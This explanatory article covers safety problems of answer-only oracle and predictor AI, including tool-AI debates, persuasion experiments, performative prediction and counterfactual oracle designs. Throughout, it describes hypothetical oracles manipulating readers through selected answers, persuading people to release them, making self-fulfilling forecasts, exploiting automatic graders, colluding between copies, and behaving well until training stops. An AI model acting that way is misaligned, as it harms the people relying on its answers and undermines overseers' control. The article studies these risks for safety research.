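# Oracle and predictor AI: safety problems in systems that only answer questions

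## What is an answer-only AI, and how could its answers do harm?

An answer-only AI responds to questions and does nothing else. It doesn't send emails, move money or run machinery; a person reads its answers and decides what to do. AI safety researchers have discussed such systems since at least the 2000s as a way to benefit from a machine far more intelligent than people without giving it the power to act. The design appeals because bad advice has no effect until somebody follows it, and people can refuse. The objections are mostly technical and concern how such a system would select its answers and what effects an answer has once somebody has read it.

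An *oracle* is an AI whose only effect on the world is through its answers to questions. A *predictor* is a system trained to forecast what will be observed or estimate how probable something is, and engineers can use one as an oracle by phrasing their questions as requests for forecasts. A *tool*, as the philanthropy researcher Holden Karnofsky used the word, works out and displays information or plans and leaves every action to a human. An *agent* selects and carries out actions to bring about some outcome, as a self-driving car does. The term "oracle" describes only a system's output, so an oracle may or may not have goals. Karnofsky's term "tool" also describes how the system works internally, and much of the early dispute was about that difference.

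### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky developed the argument while he was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He set it out first in a 2011 exchange with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, then in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that studied the risks of advanced AI. A reader reposted the relevant part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

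His example is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes it can change a setting and get another. The score doesn't depend on whether the user accepts the route, so the program isn't optimized to trick anyone into accepting it.

Karnofsky then described agents and tools as two-step programs that share a first step: calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A. A tool instead summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well on P. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can turn an agent into a tool, or the reverse, by replacing the second step. He thought nearly all existing software allowed this.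 IBM's question-answering system Watson, for instance, could display its ranked candidate answers instead of speaking one aloud on a quiz show. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence in general can be separated into the same two steps.

Karnofsky argued that a tool has no motives to contain. P governs the program's calculation, but no line of the code is an instruction to make P large in the world, so he wrote that describing the program as wanting something is a category error. For the same reason, he refused to call it a caged oracle. The oracles he had seen discussed were either hostile systems held in a box by force or systems carefully built to want to answer helpfully, and he thought the second kind was about as hard to build as a safe agent. A tool may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that is an ordinary bug, and the user can look at how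 the tool reached its answer.

He anticipated the obvious objections. If a tool needs more data, it can recommend collecting some. If people want it to improve itself, they can run the improvement for a set number of rounds and stop with a new tool. And he argued that anyone who builds an agent anyway, in a hurry for power, would never have waited for a theory of safe agents.

### The oracle in the box

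In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) started with the case that Karnofsky had set aside. They defined an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and they worried about a system that was much more intelligent than its users and might have flawed goals. Karnofsky complained that the paper assumed an oracle is an agent in a box. That is a fair reading of the paper, but a safety analysis has good reason to start with the harder case.

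Physical containment can block other ways for an oracle to affect the world, but the oracle is useless unless its answers get out. An answer changes what its reader believes, and so what the reader does. If a health ministry asks which of two drugs to approve, the reply may determine which drug a million people take. An oracle with some preference about the world could pursue it through its choice of answers, often without lying, by selecting which true things to mention and in what order.

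"Answer the question" is an incomplete instruction for an oracle, because its builders must also decide whether a good answer is a true one, a useful one, or one that the asker understands. A system graded only on truth can return correct trivia, while one graded on the asker's satisfaction will tend to flatter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, argued that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, since it must choose what to learn and which lines of thought to pursue. Karnofsky found this argument vague, and it doesn't refute his point that a search can be directed at finding a good answer without being directed at changing the world.

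Some questions are riskier than others. "Is this proof valid?" has few possible answers, and another program can check them. "How should the government respond to this epidemic?" requires a plan with many parts, most of which nobody can test before relying on them, and so many replies could seem acceptable that a harmful one might go unnoticed. Questions about what people will do pose another problem, because those people may hear the answer and change their behavior. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

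### Yudkowsky's reply and the line it turns on

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, accepted that a system that only shows plans might be the best design, but denied that it would be simple or obviously safe. He wrote that the instruction "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" is "just more English", and that the danger appears when somebody tries to turn it into mathematics.

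Yudkowsky examined the pseudocode that Karnofsky had written for Tallinn. It builds a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) from the user's request, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky counted four components that nobody knew how to build: one to work out what the user wants, one to model the world, one to find good plans without trying every possible plan, and one to explain the chosen plan to a human.

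The planner is harder to build than the map example suggests. Anyone can compute where a sequence of turns leaves a Rubik's Cube, but people needed 15 years to prove that some position requires at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did it by inventing new algorithms. A planner that beats people at open-ended problems would have to invent new algorithms too, and its suggestions would then reflect the quirks of its search as well as the goal it was given.

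The explainer bears more directly on safety. The full explanation for why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. Similarly, if a system says a certain DNA sequence will yield a protein that cures cancer, people cannot confirm for themselves that the protein folds as claimed. The user is then taking the plan on faith, so Karnofsky's safeguard of having a person review the plan no longer works. The natural fix is to make "the user understands the plan" part of what the system scores, but the system would then select its explanations by their predicted effect on a human mind.

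Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, to show where that can lead. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that he will unavoidably die soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable. He despairs and ends his life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. Scoring answers by how good the outcome is, instead of how accurate the user's beliefs are, replaces this problem with another, since a false statement may then lead to the outcome the system rates highest.

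Karnofsky's defenders thought that Yudkowsky had quietly turned the tool back into an agent. The disagreement depends on how one reads a single line of the pseudocode, the prediction function. A commenter on Karnofsky's objection noticed that it could predict either what would happen if people *carried out* action A or what would happen if the program *displayed* A. Under the first reading, the program ranks only treatments, which excludes the message of doom. Under the second, it ranks messages by their effects on readers, so a manipulative message can score highly.

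One defender proposed building the first meaning into the program. The program would model a world in which the user is replaced by a stand-in who always follows recommendations, find the best recommendation in that world, and give it to the real user. If told to make the user happy, it might well recommend drugs, but it would do so openly, and the user could decline. This is a real gain, but it doesn't help the reader who cannot check the protein. The proposal also assumes that a programmer wrote the prediction function and can inspect it. Today's leading systems are trained neural networks, which contain no such hand-written function.

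The defenders also made a point about definitions. A commenter described a tool as a function that takes a list of options with their values and returns the number of the best one. Whoever reads the number decides what to do next, so acting on an oracle's output does not make the oracle an agent, just as following a map does not make the map a driver. That is correct, but a tool together with a person who always follows its recommendations will get the same things done as an agent. How much safety the human step provides depends on how often the human would refuse, and on whether people keep the step at all. Yudkowsky observed that computers reallocate memory and trading programs make trades without human approval. The essayist Gwern Branwen later developed the economic pressure to remove the human step into a separate argument.

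### Can answers alone move people?

All of this assumes that text on a screen can change beliefs and behaviour enough to matter. That was mostly conjecture in 2012, but experimenters have since measured the effect.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The experimenters compared the change in their ratings with the change in a control group that had talked to an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters were paid for preparation time and offered cash prizes.

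| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters, coached on the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers raised donations to Save the Children by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

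The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the experimenters held it to human length and typing speed, it made about 12 and tied with the coached debaters. Restricting an oracle to short answers would thus still leave it as persuasive as a very good human persuader. The results also weaken the case for relying on readers as a safeguard. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was inaccurate.

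The effects faded. The shift caused by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

A field experiment gives stronger grounds for doubt. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues infer that survey experiments probably overstate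 the danger to democracies, because chatbot users don't have to sit through a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the persuasive power seen in studies has appeared in the real world.

Both arguments are about mass opinion, but people use an oracle differently. They choose to consult it about a question they are about to decide, and they read the reply closely. This makes consulting an oracle more like the open conversation than the eight weeks of passing remarks, even if the oracle's purpose were hidden.

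These systems were told to persuade, so the experiments show that they can do it, not that they are inclined to. But AI systems can also persuade when told only to inform. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI systems talk with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, varying one feature of the exchange at a time. Belief fell about as much when the AI was told to inform as when it was told to persuade, and a single tailored message also worked. Only an AI told to argue without facts did markedly worse. The AI told to inform still gave counterarguments, so it was hardly neutral, but it was doing roughly what people would ask of an oracle. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) also reports shifts in opinion in spoken conversations where the AI had no explicit instruction to persuade.

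### Three routes to harm

Influence of this kind is dangerous when something steers it. Three separate things could steer it, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

Training might leave an oracle with its own preferences about how the world goes. It would then choose its answers, many of them true, to lead readers towards the outcomes it prefers. Karnofsky's argument best addresses this case, the hostile oracle in the box, because a system without aims has no outcome to steer readers towards.

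Grading a forecaster on accuracy may reward influence, since a forecast earns full marks even when it comes true because people believed it, as Bur's patient believed his. Training keeps whatever scores well, so a system could learn to make such forecasts without any hidden ambition. The counterfactual oracle, a design that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, is a remedy for this specific problem.

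A predictor may also do harm by imitating a dangerous author. Developers train language models to continue a text as its writer would have. If the most likely writer of the requested document is a manipulative AI, the accurate continuation is what that AI would have written. The reader then receives the manipulator's text even if the predictor has no aims and its training never rewarded influence.

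## How can rewarding accurate forecasts reward changing the outcome?

A forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts, because people learn of the forecast and react. Such a forecast is called a *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app that names the fastest route, which may then jam because so many drivers take it.

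When people act on a forecast, they can make it look more or less accurate than it was. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted after discharge. Staff give those patients extra care, some patients stay well, and the forecasts for them look wrong. The other predicts which patients will die. Doctors may respond to a bleak forecast by withdrawing life-saving treatment, and if the patient then dies, the forecast counts as correct.

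### Forecasts that stay true once people hear them

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people's reactions can falsify them. Herbert Simon answered him in 1954, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). They used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecaster can account for the public's reaction and still be right. A forecast that remains correct after it is announced is called *self-consistent*, or a fixed point.

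Let f(p) be the probability of a single event after somebody announces the forecast p. The forecast is self-consistent if f(p) equals p. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the graph of f starts on or above the line where f(p) equals p and ends on or below it. If f changes smoothly with p, the graph must therefore meet the line, so a self-consistent forecast exists. If f jumps, there may be no such forecast. Suppose a town evacuates whenever the forecast chance of flood deaths exceeds 50%, and evacuation cuts the chance from 80% to 10%. Every forecast up to 50% is then too low, and every forecast above 50% is too high.

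*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning and distinguished two goals a developer might have. A *performatively stable* model best fits the data that appear once people are using it, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error of any model when each model's effect on the data is counted. For a single forecast, stability is the same as self-consistency. The stable and optimal forecasts differ even for a coin whose bias depends slightly on the forecast, and the safety problem comes from that difference.

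### Where the guarantee of honesty fails

A *proper scoring rule* grades forecasts so that honest reporting gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for reporting p when the true probability is q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as high as S(p, q) for every p, and strictly proper if every dishonest report scores lower.

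Squared error is a familiar example. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the square of the gap between outcome and forecast. The expected penalty then has two parts:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how far the report is from the truth. When q is fixed, a forecaster can reduce only the second part, by reporting q. When q depends on p, the forecaster can also lower the penalty by making the event more predictable.

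Suppose announcing a forecast of p makes the event's true probability 0.3 + 0.5p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. When we substitute 0.3 + 0.5p for q in the formula, the p² terms cancel and the expected penalty is 0.3 − 0.1p, which falls as the forecast rises.

| Forecast announced | True probability afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
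| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The best-scoring report is therefore 1. This report raises the event's probability to 0.8, but it is false because it presents the event as certain when it fails to happen one time in five. The misreport adds a penalty of 0.04, but it reduces the penalty from unpredictability by more, from 0.24 to 0.16. The predictor needs no preference about the event itself, and the arithmetic is the same if the event is a bank failure.

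The incentive to change the outcome remains under a different scoring rule, though the numbers change. Developers train language models with the logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. The penalty for being wrong grows without limit as the forecaster approaches certainty, so the predictor stops short of 1. In the example, the forecast with the best expected score is about 0.82, which makes the true probability about 0.71. The distortion is smaller when the forecast has less influence on the outcome. If the event's probability is 0.48 + 0.2p, the self-consistent forecast is still 0.6, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 0.63.

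### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better. They also showed that this mismatch is normal. If the public's reaction is a smooth function drawn at random from a broad class, there is zero probability that a best-scoring forecast short of certainty is also self-consistent.

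Moving the forecast in the example from an honest 0.6 to 0.61 leaves it 0.005 away from the event's resulting probability, which adds 0.000025 to the expected penalty once squared. The same step makes the event more predictable, which lowers the expected penalty by about 0.001, forty times as much. For small steps away from an honest forecast, the penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the step, while the gain from influencing the event grows in direct proportion to it. An honest forecast therefore gets the best expected score only where a small step would bring no such gain.

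For squared error and a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound limits the gap between the report and the resulting probability to the strength of the influence times the report's distance from one half. In the running example that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the actual gap is 0.2. They also simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring report differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers. These were toy situations, and nobody has measured how strongly a real oracle's forecasts would affect events, but errors of that size would matter in most decisions.

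A better scoring rule can solve only part of this problem. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that make the best-scoring report as close to honest as one likes. However, the penalty for a given error must vary exponentially across the probability scale. A mistake near 2/3 might be penalized vastly more than the same mistake near 1/2, and a system trained this way could become less accurate wherever the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to honest.

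### True forecasts of bad outcomes

Honesty would not be enough, because a self-consistent forecast can describe a terrible result. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula for the readers' reaction, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability of a run. An honest forecaster could announce 10%, and the bank would probably survive, or announce 90%, and it would probably fail.

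Squared error gives the predictor no reason to prefer the first forecast, because both have an expected penalty of 0.09. The lowest expected penalty under this formula, 0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, after which a run happens with a probability of about 95%. A predictor that minimised its penalty would therefore help to destroy a bank that would probably have survived if it had given a different, accurate forecast.

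Even weak feedback can move a self-consistent forecast far from what would otherwise have happened. A donor might plan to give a charity £1 million, but first ask the charity to predict the gift and then give £1 less than the prediction. The only prediction that can come true is zero. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2 million, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. The amount originally planned doesn't affect the answer in either case.

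Few donors behave like this, and most forecasts affect events only a little. The risk is greater when a forecast suggests a new course of action. If a trusted oracle predicts that a healthy company will make no profit next year, the owner may conclude that something is badly wrong and close the business, which makes the forecast true.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) argues against trying to remove an oracle's influence, since people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by what they learn. It argues that the danger is the oracle's freedom to pick among several self-consistent answers, and proposes that the oracle report a set of values fixed by a rule. That would address the choice between 10% and 90%, but it is less clear that it would help in the donor example, where the only self-consistent answer is bad.

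### Would ordinary training produce such a predictor?

The argument so far assumes that the predictor maximises its expected score, taking into account how its forecast affects the outcome. Training may not produce such a system. Developers train most predictors on past data, and a forecast of last year's election cannot change its result. The true probabilities are fixed during training, so the guarantee of a proper scoring rule holds.

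Regular retraining on new data doesn't obviously change this. Suppose a forecaster in the running example first announces 0, then each round announces the frequency that followed its previous forecast. It announces 0.3, then 0.45, then 0.525, and approaches 0.6. It never learns to announce 1, despite the advantage of doing so, because each update fits the forecast to the latest outcomes as if the forecast had not affected them. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable model in this way when the error measure is suitably curved and the data don't react too sharply to changes in the model.

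Retraining still doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the bank example, the newspaper's forecast would settle at 10% if it started below 60% and at 90% if it started above. An unlucky first forecast could therefore lead to a bank run, even though the process doesn't reward anyone for causing one.

A further reason for optimism is *myopia*. A myopic predictor makes each output the best prediction at that moment and never uses one output to make later predictions easier. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) assumes this property when it describes a pure predictor. Myopia excludes schemes such as simplifying the world this year to score well next year, but not the behaviour in the running example, where announcing 1 improves the score of that same forecast. The paper itself points out that a predictor that maximises the accuracy of one forecast at a time still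 has an incentive to choose a forecast that makes itself true.

**Selection by results.** Myopia can also fail in systems designed to be myopic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test in which a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the right forecast for both is zero. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses its randomness at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model to reduce its error, almost never produced a learner that exploited this.

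Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With this addition, learners often made the false forecast that improved their later results, even though each learner's update and the measure of success were unchanged. Selection was based on results over time, so it copied learners that happened to have made their own later forecasts easier. Larger populations and more frequent selection made failures more common.

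In a second test, a learner could take a small loss now to gain more at the next step. Q-learning, a common algorithm, sometimes learned to do this without any selection, even though it was set to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept taking the forward-looking action 80–90% of the time. The algorithm's current action tended to match its previous one, so it credited the current action with a reward that the previous one had earned.

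Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's influence benefits the next one to arrive. It reduced failures in both tests to near the ordinary level, except in some settings with small populations. It did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training had raised accuracy and changed users' interests faster and further. That extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which may mean that more capable predictors are more likely to find such strategies.

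The environments were tiny, and the experimenters built in the incentive to change the outcome, so the results show that the mechanism can work but give little evidence of how often it does. Companies could still select models in a similar way. A company that releases several forecasting models and keeps whichever has the best record is selecting on results that the forecasts helped to cause. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earned high rewards, could have the same effect if developers graded forecasts after publishing them. In the running example, announcing 0.9 would earn a higher average reward than announcing 0.6, so training would shift towards 0.9.

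A predictor trained only on old data could also begin to allow for its own influence once people use it. Hubinger and colleagues observe that such data contain no case in which the model's forecast affected the outcome, so training never rewards the model for taking its influence into account. Training never penalises this either, because the data also contain no case in which the forecast should have had an effect and didn't. Training therefore doesn't settle how the model will generalise to questions about a future in which people read its answer. The data do include people reasoning about how forecasts change behaviour, and a capable model could learn to imitate that reasoning.

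One example is a model trained on past share prices that must predict a price one year ahead, for people who will trade on the answer. If the model accounts for those trades, it may look for a price that will still be correct after them. A forecast of decline could then cause the selling that lowers the price. Shareholders might be unable to avoid fulfilling the forecast, since each one who hears it is better off selling, even though all of them would prefer the price to rise.

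Hubinger and colleagues worry most that a predictor would tend to push the world towards being more predictable, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Users would reject a forecast that looked catastrophic, but this gives the predictor an incentive to find predictable futures that only look good to the people reading about them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that pushing the world towards predictability can be dangerous even if the forecast never becomes self-consistent. These risks depend on the model choosing forecasts by how well they will score after it releases them. A model that only continues the patterns in its data would not do this, and developers can't tell from the training data alone which kind they have built.

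No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored a language model on outcomes that its own forecasts could change, though such an experiment could help settle the question. The closest work tests how people respond to predictions. In one study from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same choice five times, each time learning what an AI had predicted and whether it had been right. They behaved differently depending on how the experimenters generated the predictions, and the predictions continued to affect people who had seen them fail repeatedly. The prediction system did not update, so the study cannot show whether a model would learn to exploit this influence. The results support the assumption that f(p) depends on p, even for a predictor with a poor record.

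### Making predictors compete

One remedy for a predictor that gains by making the world more predictable is to score it against a rival that gets the same gain. Suppose two predictors announce forecasts in the running example, and the public reacts to the average of the two. Each predictor's score is the other's squared error minus its own. Pushing the event towards certainty now lowers both errors, so the benefit cancels. Each predictor's best forecast works out to 0.6, whatever the other announces.

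*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) develops this idea for decisions. A decision-maker asks what would happen under each available action, then chooses one. Each forecast already specifies how people will respond, so announcing it no longer changes the probability it describes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) similarly finds that a correct forecast is possible again when it is conditional on observed facts that separate the forecast from the outcome.

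A lone predictor can still cheat by influencing which action the person takes. Hudson illustrates this with an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, adapted here to medicine. Treatment A cures half of patients and treatment B cures a quarter. An honest predictor leads the doctor to choose A and earns an expected logarithmic score of −0.69, the same as for predicting a coin toss. If it instead reports that A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses B, and the false prediction about A is never tested. B's result is easier to predict, so the predictor's expected score improves to −0.56.

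With a second predictor, each one can be given its own accuracy score minus its rival's. The doctor believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one predictor claims 20% for A, the other can truthfully report 50%, and the doctor will choose A. The dishonest predictor then scores about -0.22 and the honest one about +0.22. Hudson proved that with two or more predictors, in every equilibrium (a set of reports where no predictor gains by changing only its own), the predictors give honest forecasts for the best action and the decision-maker takes it. Only zero-sum scoring achieves this among rules that treat all outcomes alike, which don't require anyone to specify which outcomes are good.

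Hudson also trained small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the training signal deliberately included each forecast's effect on the decision. Networks trained alone became more accurate about the chosen action and less accurate about the rest, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. A version that compared two different forecasts from the same network removed it faster than training in which forecasts had no influence on the decision.

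The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, whereas real predictors would have different information and make different mistakes. Experiments with differing forecasts are encouraging, but they were run in a toy world. The list of actions must also be detailed. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can still influence what the professor orders there. Hudson shows that a search by repeated halving can handle very long lists, so the number of options is less of an obstacle than describing them fully. Forecasts for actions that nobody takes may remain inaccurate unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random among acceptable actions.

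Each predictor must also treat its rival's report as fixed. Two copies of one model might instead reason that whatever one reports, the other will too. Both would then score zero whether they lied or told the truth, so the competition would give them no reason to be honest.

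## Can an oracle be built that gains nothing by influencing the world?

Scoring predictors against each other cancels the reward for influence. A more direct approach is to grade an oracle only on outcomes that its answer cannot have affected. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the best-known design of this kind, the *counterfactual oracle*, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. For the worst case, they assumed that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gives whatever answer earns the most reward, and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it, after which it could collect the maximum reward.

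### Grading only the answers nobody reads

An episode runs as follows.

1. People ask for the value of something measurable, F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o, to a machine.
3. The machine draws a random number. With some small probability it declares an *erasure event*.
4. If there is no erasure, the machine gives the oracle zero reward and shuts it down. Only then do people see the answer.
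5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. The machine waits, looks up F in a source chosen in advance, and rewards the oracle according to how close o came.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule and I equals 1 under erasure and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is therefore the probability of erasure multiplied by the expected score given erasure. The oracle cannot change that probability, so only the score matters. With squared error, the expected penalty given erasure again has one part for unpredictability and one for misreporting:

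(variance of F given erasure) + (mean of F given erasure − o)²

The oracle can't shrink the first part, because nobody reads o in the episodes that count. It can improve its score only by setting o to the mean of F given erasure. Persuading people to release it doesn't raise the score either, because the reward is already set to zero in any episode where someone reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecasts, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people read a forecast, investors and customers react, and the company earns 0.7 times what it would otherwise have earned, plus 0.6 times the forecast.

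One company would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast of its earnings, so the trained network forecasts 6. If people do read the forecast, the company earns 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast, which comes to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle graded on what happened after publication would have done best by announcing that figure. The network's error fell to zero in episodes where the forecast was erased, but in episodes where it was read, companies earned 30% more than forecast. The network was far too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't test how a capable system would behave.

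### What the erased episodes have to supply

The quality of the answers people read is limited by how well the erased answers are graded. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is erased. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, suggested a similar commitment for choosing which research team to fund. If the oracle's answer is erased, the funder picks two teams at random, pays both for a year and compares them. The oracle names the team it predicts will win such comparisons most consistently.

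The automatic grader must also be hard for the oracle to exploit. Armstrong offered prizes for safe and useful questions, and one entrant proposed asking the oracle to predict the best future posts on an AI safety forum. A program would grade the prediction by its similarity to the posts people later wrote. The entrant noted that the oracle might instead produce text that exploited flaws in the program.

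Feedback is also scarce. If the machine erases the answer in one episode out of 100, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 grades, and each grade has to wait until the outcome is known. People must also do without the erased answers, and they will be tempted to ask again.

The design fails if people ask the question again after an erasure hides the oracle's forecast. If the first oracle can anticipate that people will ask a second oracle and read its answer, its best forecast describes a world that the second oracle has influenced. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that people could cause the same problem by rephrasing a question to a single oracle.

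The problem can arise even if everyone follows the rules. In the same essay's example, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if its own answer will stay hidden but people will read the other's. In the company experiment, two such oracles would each forecast 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast. The only solution is for both to forecast 10.5, which is the self-consistent forecast, even though each oracle ignores its own influence.

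Having the oracle predict a world in which it doesn't exist doesn't help, because people there would want to build another. Excluding all oracles from the predicted world would solve this, but the forecasts would then describe a world very unlike the real one. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to make such forecasts either, since randomly erasing its answers can't produce a world without oracles to grade them against.

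### Does the trained system ignore its influence?

The derivation applies to a system that maximises the stated reward. But training yields a network that scored well, and networks with quite different aims could have scored equally well. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores every connection between its answer and the world. A counterfactual oracle may not be consequence-blind. A person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman is answering a question about a fictional world, but may still pick the answer that will impress their friends. An oracle could likewise describe the world in which nobody reads its answer, while choosing its words for their effect on the real world.

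An oracle would have a reason to influence the world if it optimised its score over many questions. One that maximised its total accuracy would gain from a rapid stream of easy questions, and one that minimised its total error would gain from being asked fewer. In either case, it could gain more by changing which questions came later than it lost by slightly distorting an answer now. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design requires the oracle's reward to depend on a single episode, but this does not guarantee that the trained network will optimise only for that episode.

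Erasure gives some protection. The machine draws its random number after the oracle answers, so the oracle can't limit its distortions to ungraded episodes, and continued training would tend to correct a regular distortion. This wouldn't stop a system that behaved well until its developers stopped updating it and then began distorting its answers.

There is also some reason to expect a network to report honestly by default. A system that seeks the best score must estimate the probabilities and then calculate which report would score best. When forecasts can't affect outcomes, the estimates are already the best report, so a network that skips the second step does just as well with less computation. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* presents this as a reason for hope, but offers no training method that makes consequence-blindness more likely.

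### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, must choose its answer from a list that people have judged safe in advance, which might be as short as "yes" and "no". Because people always read the answer, they can grade it by their own judgement. For example, they could fund both the project the oracle picks and one chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

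Answers that are safe separately may be unsafe when combined. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. The design still works if they can check and reward the first half before requesting the second. But if they can grade only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a 10-bit message that nobody has judged safe.

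Limiting an oracle to a short list of possible answers does not prevent self-fulfilling answers either. An oracle rewarded for naming the stock that will rise most might do best by naming a small company whose price will jump when investors hear the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. The person asking must know beforehand that a question meets this condition, and this is hardest for the questions where an oracle would be most useful.

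### An answer about a world the reader has left

Heitzig objects to asking the counterfactual question of how likely an event is if the reader never learns the answer, because reading the answer makes that premise false. A manager who plans around a predicted profit of 6 is using the wrong figure, because the company will earn 7.8. The objection matters little for an eclipse or a mathematical proof, but it is serious for prices, elections, epidemics and anything else that depends on what people expect.

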